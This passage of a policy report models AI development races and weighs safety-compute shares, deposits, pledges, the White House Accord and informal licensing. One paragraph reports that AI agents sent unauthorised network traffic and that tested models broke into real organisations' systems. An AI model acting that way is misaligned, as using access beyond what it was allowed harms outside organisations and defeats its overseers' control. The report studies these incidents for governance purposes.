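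Gan is less certain about whose compute to take. Cutting capability research gives safety research more time, but it also delays better models and the release of research chips to customers. If customers could use all those chips, taking compute from customers causes a smaller loss at the smallest of the three sacrifices in the table. Above a sacrifice of about 30 per cent of services, cutting capability research causes the smaller loss.

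The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of the compute. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be above or below 64 per cent.

The risk figures shouldn't go into a law, because they depend on judgments about takeoff speed and danger that nobody has measured. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the most finely adjusted rule reduces it to about 14 per cent. If the full-speed risk is 10 per cent, the rule reduces it to about 5. The conclusion about who should pay is the same at 25 per cent, but a different assumption about how customers value extra compute can reverse it.

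Gan also tests a rule that fixes the shares before the authority knows how well safety research works. In ten versions of the technology, the fixed rule comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best choice on the same list of options. But when safety research also speeds up capability research, the gap can reach 5.9 points, even at the smallest of the three sacrifices. So it may be more valuable to learn how much the safety share speeds up capability research than to learn exactly how well safety research works. Publication would help to show the size of that effect on capability.

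### If safety research doesn't work

A reserved share fixes how the developer uses its chips, but the resulting safety depends on whether the research succeeds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar model to compare reserved shares with pauses and a direct limit on risk. One rule it tests resembles the AI Futures Project's floors, with 25 per cent for safety and 7.7 per cent for capability research. This rule extends the timeline from 18 months to 30, which uses up the year of delay that the model allows before a rival might catch up.

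If safety research produces nothing, these floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer operates dangerous models for longer and learns nothing from the extra time. In ten versions where safety research has some effect, the floors reduce the chance of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 points. If the research produces nothing, a safety share taken only from customers wastes their compute but adds no danger, because capability arrives on the original dates. So a designer who has real doubts about safety research has a reason to take the first few points of the share from customers.

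Under a risk limit, the authority sets the maximum risk and the developer takes as long as it needs to meet it. In Gan's main example, the limit is a risk of about 5 per cent per month for the whole industry. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times as risky as the limit allows, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. This takes about 17 months if all the compute goes to safety research. If the research is only 57 per cent as productive as assumed, it takes all 30 months available before the deadline, which leaves no time to build the model. If it is any less productive, no rule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

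One plan that does keep both is for the developer to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then repeat the original development path. Because total compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only 12.5 per cent of it instead of 50. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed, and at that level it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. It reduces the value of customer services over five years by 13 per cent, and customers get nothing for the first 30 months. Companies are unlikely to volunteer for this, and Gan assumes in both models that the developer obeys.

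### Backing a share with money

The deterrence condition can be used to calculate the penalty that these models leave out. If the developer with 100,000 chips and a 25 per cent safety share secretly moves 5,000 of its 25,000 safety chips to capability research, the diverted computing time is worth $87.6 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. With the same chances of correct and wrongful punishment as before, the deposit and fine together have to reach about $195 million.

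If auditors check every quarter with the same accuracy, the developer gains about $22 million between checks, and a deposit of $49 million is enough. But market rent may understate what the chips are worth to a developer that can't buy more of them. If the developer values them at five times the rent, the deposit required with quarterly checks rises to $243 million. A custodian that controls the safety chips directly, and runs only logged jobs on them, would make diversion difficult and could require a much smaller deposit of money.

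## Pledges or law: how developers respond to one another

The deposit in the last section had to outweigh what a single developer gains by breaking a rule, but that gain depends partly on the developer's rivals. A developer that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a developer that expects this may skip the tests too. A regime therefore has to influence several developers at once, either through pledges they make alongside one another or through a law that binds them all.

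### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose either to race or to restrain themselves, for example by finishing safety tests before a release. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Developer A gains 1 by racing, whatever developer B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

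Suppose A posts a deposit that it may lose if it races. If the expected loss is exactly 1, racing earns A no more than restraint. If the expected loss is more than 1, A does better to restrain itself whatever B does. But A has no reason to post the deposit alone, because B would still race and A would get 1, when it could have got 2 by posting no deposit and racing too.

A custodian can solve this by making the deposits binding only if both developers post them. If A signs and B refuses, A gets its money back and both race and get 2 each, as they would have done anyway. If both sign, both restrain themselves and get 3 each. Signing can't make A worse off, and it makes A better off if B signs too.

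These payoffs ignore the cost of the deposit itself. At the last section's odds, where the authority punishes half of all breaches and 5 per cent of compliant developers, the deposit has to be 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2 units. A compliant developer can expect to lose 0.11 units to mistakes and, at 8 per cent, to pay 0.18 for tying up the money. That leaves it with 2.7, which is still better than racing. If the authority punishes only a quarter of breaches and 15 per cent of compliant developers, the deposit rises to 10 units. Mistakes then cost 1.5 and tying up the money costs 0.8, which leaves 0.7, so both developers would rather race than join the scheme.

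### A rival outside the regime

Suppose a third developer, C, is outside the regime and races. This lowers A's and B's payoffs by 2 units each, leaving each with 1 if both keep restraining themselves. If they both race too, each gains 1 from its own speed but loses a further d from the other's. Each then gets 2 − d, so their agreement is still worth keeping if d is more than 1.

The size of d depends on what A and B are worried about. If each racing developer adds its own risk of a serious accident, a second may do as much harm as the first. With d at 2, A and B would get nothing if everyone raced, so they should keep restraining themselves even though C doesn't. But if they are worried about losing customers, C may already have taken most of those they stood to lose. In that case d is near zero, each gives up 1 unit by honouring the agreement, and the agreement will probably collapse.

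The custodian could require C to sign before any deposit binds. If d is near zero, C then gets a payoff of about 3 if it signs and everyone restrains themselves, or 2 if it refuses and everyone races, so it signs. If A and B had gone ahead without it, C would have stayed out, because its payoff from racing against two restrained rivals is 4. But this clause gives every developer a veto, including one that values the race more highly than these payoffs assume. A law can cover C without its consent, provided C is within the law's reach.

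### Three developers in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. It uses the takeoff period from the last section, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each developer chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research, puts 5 per cent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three. If they survive, a single winner takes half of the industry's final value. Arriving a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other raises a developer's chance of winning from 33 to 55 per cent.

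The important quantity is how much danger another month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, delay costs the industry only 0.25 per cent a month, because profits arrive later. A developer deciding alone needs a much larger reduction:

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month

The 3 is there because one developer slowing alone reduces the industry's danger by only a third as much as all three slowing together. The second term, the loss from falling behind in the contest, is the advantage of a month's lead (0.075) multiplied by the number of rivals and by the winner's share of the value. The total is 33 times the figure under the common rule.

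| Scenario | Share for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three restrains itself | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals about 20 | 57% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
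| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the same limit achieves when it binds all three. By the model's formulas, that developer would also finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning would fall from a third to about 1 per cent. Under a milder limit, which cuts a developer's research share to 5 per cent, the risk falls to 65 per cent if one developer complies and to 40 per cent if all three do.

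In the model, a rule that fixes only the safety share loses some of its benefit because developers move all their remaining compute into capability research. If every developer has to give 25 per cent of its compute to safety research, developers raise their capability share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Judging by the last section's figures, the risk would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had kept their capability share at 50 per cent, so their response cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the risk falls to 4.1 per cent.

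That response leaves no compute for customers. It is possible only because Gan omits customer revenue from the developers' payoffs, so real developers would probably keep some compute for customers.

All of these figures depend on judgments about a scenario that nobody has observed. The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. This makes the 18 months an input, so only the 69 months is a finding. If the full-speed risk is assumed to be 25 per cent, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent. If it is assumed to be below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan argues that the risk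 of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

The common rule also maximizes the developers' combined profits, but that standard leaves out customers, who would wait almost six years for models they could otherwise have in 18 months.

Even so, the model supports the last section's doubt that money alone can deter a developer when the whole market is at stake. If winning the market were worth $100 billion, a year's lead would be worth about $22 billion to a developer. With the same odds as before, it would take a deposit of almost $50 billion to deter the developer from taking that lead.

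Gan finds one other arrangement that removes the incentive to race. In the model, if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

### When profit alone slows developers down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more hopeful account, in which two profit-seeking firms may restrain themselves without government intervention. At any moment, each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances by itself at a fixed fraction of full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

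In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half of full speed. A firm's profit growth rises by 2 for each unit of speed it gains and falls by 1 for each unit its rival gains. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each moves faster by 0.5, so their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Racing is therefore more profitable for both firms when the rate of disaster it causes is below 0.5. If the rival will race whatever happens, slowing down lowers a firm's profit growth by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the firm keeps racing until the rate of disaster passes 1.

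| Rate of disaster from racing | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They can't sustain a safe pace |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | They race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | They can sustain a safe pace, and racing regardless is no longer stable |

Pledges are most useful in the middle range, where both firms prefer the safe pace and neither gains by leaving it if it believes that a breach will restart the race. But a firm that slows down is worse off if its rival never does. In the example, at a rate of 0.9, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, but would get 0.3448 by racing. It is as if racing against a restrained rival in the earlier game had a payoff of 2.5 instead of 4. Each developer would then want to restrain itself if it trusted the other to do the same, and a deposit would mainly give them a reason to trust each other.

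Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, the two limits in the table fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leading firm may race forever, even if it would have kept to a safe pace from the beginning.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a firm that hides its work can build a lead before its rival responds. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that secretly develops a model at full speed for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if cheating is detected soon enough. With the example's values and a constant rate of disaster, the longest detection delay they can tolerate is about seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Cheating is more tempting when racing is less dangerous,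 so monitoring has to be quicker.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in a company could shorten the delay. A register that opens an entry before training would have some of the same effect, especially if cloud companies' records confirmed the entry.

The two models reach different conclusions largely because they allow different responses. In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so nobody can threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that threat restrains the firms. A regime that lets developers see one another's speed would make Fudenberg and Koh's model a better description of the industry. But their model has only two firms, research costs them nothing, and both know exactly where the safety boundary lies. Real developers disagree about that boundary, and one might call its rival's ordinary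 progress a breach.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race online in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

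A player who won or tied could still lose everything at the end. The probability of this was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

These rules make a single Unsafe choice very tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and collects 110.4 points, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing them even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round at that maximum risk, each can expect only 6.8 points.

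Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict Unsafe choices either.

The following results come from analyses that the researchers hadn't planned in advance. When a player had chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, though this result was significant only when the analysis also included the player's first choice. Players who began with Unsafe tended to choose it again later.

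The result about copying matters most for a regime because it suggests that one developer's visible breach can spread. It also gives some support to the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since people responded to what their rival had done. But the evidence is weak. An opponent's last choice depends on everything before it, so the association may not be causal. The players were individuals on a website, and each risked only their own points, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Nobody in the experiment could make a pledge or post a deposit.

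Language models cost less than human players but are not yet as reliable. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race. Models that could recite the rules sometimes failed to track who was ahead, and describing the same game differently could change their choices. An authority that wants to test a deposit rule before adopting it would learn more by adding the deposit to the experiment with people.

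### The record of voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing it, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. But outsiders can't rely on a commitment without evidence that the company is keeping it.

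In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Under its revised policy, it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In the game, a developer that restrains itself while an equally advanced rival races gets the worst payoff in the table, and Anthropic's earlier promise could have required it to accept that outcome.

The chief executives returned to the subject in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*. Such access could shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it doesn't give the evaluators any power. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't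 stop anything.

Evaluators may also learn of incidents late, because a developer that has pledged to report them can't report those it hasn't yet recognised. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

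Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful test for any such promise. The promise should name the person who owns the decision, give a date, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. They would start with publication, which one company can do alone. Contracts would then give outsiders a power to stop, and legislation would make that power permanent. Publishing who holds which power takes a developer little effort and doesn't slow it down, which largely avoids the problem of moving first but also means that publication won't slow the race.

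Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, including US medical-device regulation and the EU's AI Act, and considers laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. He includes these commitments because they govern the most capable models in practice. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, and Rost acknowledges that the comparison can't separate weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing more capable systems.

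### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes its four layers, each company would have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies would also meet regularly to set safety standards.

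The accord sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, and doesn't limit how fast they develop. In Gan's model, each developer therefore gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits could still lower the risk if they led companies to do more or better safety research, but developers would offset part of that reduction by racing faster, as they do under the 25 per cent rule. The model contains no auditors, so it can't show whether the audits would work.

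Microsoft isn't one of the six developers in the agreement, although it had published a draft code of conduct for its own models two weeks earlier. Its absence is therefore less worrying than that of a rival with no code at all.

The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Making the four layers compulsory would cover companies that didn't sign and give an authority rules to enforce. Each company would still choose how fast to develop AI, so a legislature that wants to slow development would have to write that limit separately.

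### From testing agreements to something like a licence

The US government has tested some models before release under agreements with their developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements gave the institute no power to block a release, so in this report's terms they were close to notification combined with testing.

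The arrangement has since become harder to classify. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI innovation and security. MacCarthy describes the administration's safety review as voluntary, while *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls its framework a de facto licensing system. As of 13 October, the administration had not published the framework. Conner lists open questions about which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

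Both descriptions could be accurate, because a government can make refusal expensive in many ways without passing a law. Suppose a developer earns $400 million a year in profit from government contracts and sees a 50% chance of losing them if it releases a model against officials' wishes. Its expected loss is $200 million, which equals the gain from releasing early in the last section's example. It therefore waits for officials to agree even though no statute requires it to, and the contracts act as a deposit that it never agreed to post.

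Officials can use export permits, chip supplies or the threat of an investigation in the same way. This can be faster than legislation and may be the only option while Congress is divided. But a licensing statute normally specifies what an applicant must prove, how long the decision will take and where to appeal, and an informal system may specify none of these. Informal pressure also has the most power over companies that sell to the government and the least over laboratories that don't need the government's favour.

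A notification duty can move towards licensing more openly. In 2024, Belfield sketched a path in which developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments beforehand, and eventually might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches do. Release would follow a similar path, from sharing test results to waiting for authorisation. He expects little extra burden because developers already assess such runs internally. That is reasonable while they only have to share the assessment, but an approval requirement would let an official refuse or delay a run that costs billions of dollars.

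If the government intends to have a veto, it would be better to say so in published rules. The rules should at least define the covered models, set a deadline after which the developer may proceed, and provide an appeal. If the government doesn't intend to have a veto, it should keep test results away from the officials who award contracts and export permits.

### Rewards for joining

A reward can replace the clause that makes deposits binding only if everyone posts. In the two-developer game, suppose the government gives each developer that posts a deposit a benefit worth more than 1 unit. A does better to post even if B races, because 1 plus the reward is more than 2. If A has posted and is restraining itself, B also does better to post, because 3 plus the reward is more than 4. Unlike the clause, the reward requires the government to provide a benefit to both developers, but it also prevents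 either one from vetoing the scheme by refusing to sign.

Belfield proposes rewarding developers that accept oversight with access to advanced chips. Only those developers could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run, and states would need a certified system of regulation before they could import them. This would be a strong incentive because chips are scarce and every developer needs them. But a developer without the reward couldn't compete, so the scheme would amount to a licence to train. The incentive would also be weaker for a developer that already owns a large cluster. And a government that depends on its leading laboratories may be unwilling to cut one off, as the laboratory will know.

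Protection from antitrust law is a cheaper reward, and developers may need it anyway, because an agreement between rivals to delay better models closely resembles an agreement to restrict output. Gan reports a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. US law already provides partial protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures and standards work by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also face only actual damages, rather than the triple damages usually available in antitrust cases.

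The Act rewards companies for registering. A similar provision for AI could protect developers that register a safety agreement and publish its terms. Gan would distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from those on prices or output, but admits that the model doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless. If two developers delayed their next models together, they could keep charging high prices for the current ones. The protection should therefore cover specified tests and research limits and expire unless the authority renews it. A statute that imposed the limits directly would mostly avoid the problem, because the developers would have nothing to agree on.

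### Objections to a mandate

Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz for the view that intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Incumbents could cite the racing models as a reason to keep newcomers out. In Gan's results, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two developers to 81 per cent with four. But the model leaves out prices and customers' losses, which are the usual reasons for wanting more competitors. Scaling deposits to what a developer could gain from a breach, as the last section suggested, would at least avoid using the size of deposits as a barrier.

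Rigidity is a stronger objection to rules about speed than to registration. An outdated registration form collects some useless facts, but an outdated limit on research could hold back harmless work for years. Such limits therefore need scheduled reviews even more than coverage thresholds do. Companies can revise a pledge quickly, but Anthropic's experience shows that they can also use this freedom to weaken it.

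A developer might also move abroad. A law like New York's would still apply if the developer served users in the jurisdiction, but the developer could avoid a limit on training by training in another country. Gan's common rule concerns training, so it would need export controls on chips or similar laws elsewhere to support it.

The most serious objection concerns foreign rivals. Amodei himself says that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute's claim that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They reply with a model of two states that can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If the states are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear losing control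 of AI, both race. If they consider a loss of control harmful enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these cases, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. A state that is well ahead may pause while the other races to catch up.

The paper, which hasn't been peer reviewed, cites open letters and opinion polls as evidence that fear of losing control is growing, but these are weak evidence of what governments would do. Its model shows that a foreign rival isn't always a reason to race, but that objection is still strongest when the two countries are close, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

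Gan's common rule with a limited delay gives a rough estimate of how much a country could reduce risk within its lead. If the US were a year ahead and used the whole year, the modelled risk would fall from 75 to 47 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under unlimited delay. A law could base its limits on this lead and relax them if a rival catches up. The authority would then need its own estimate of foreign progress, because the developers it regulates would have an incentive to exaggerate it.
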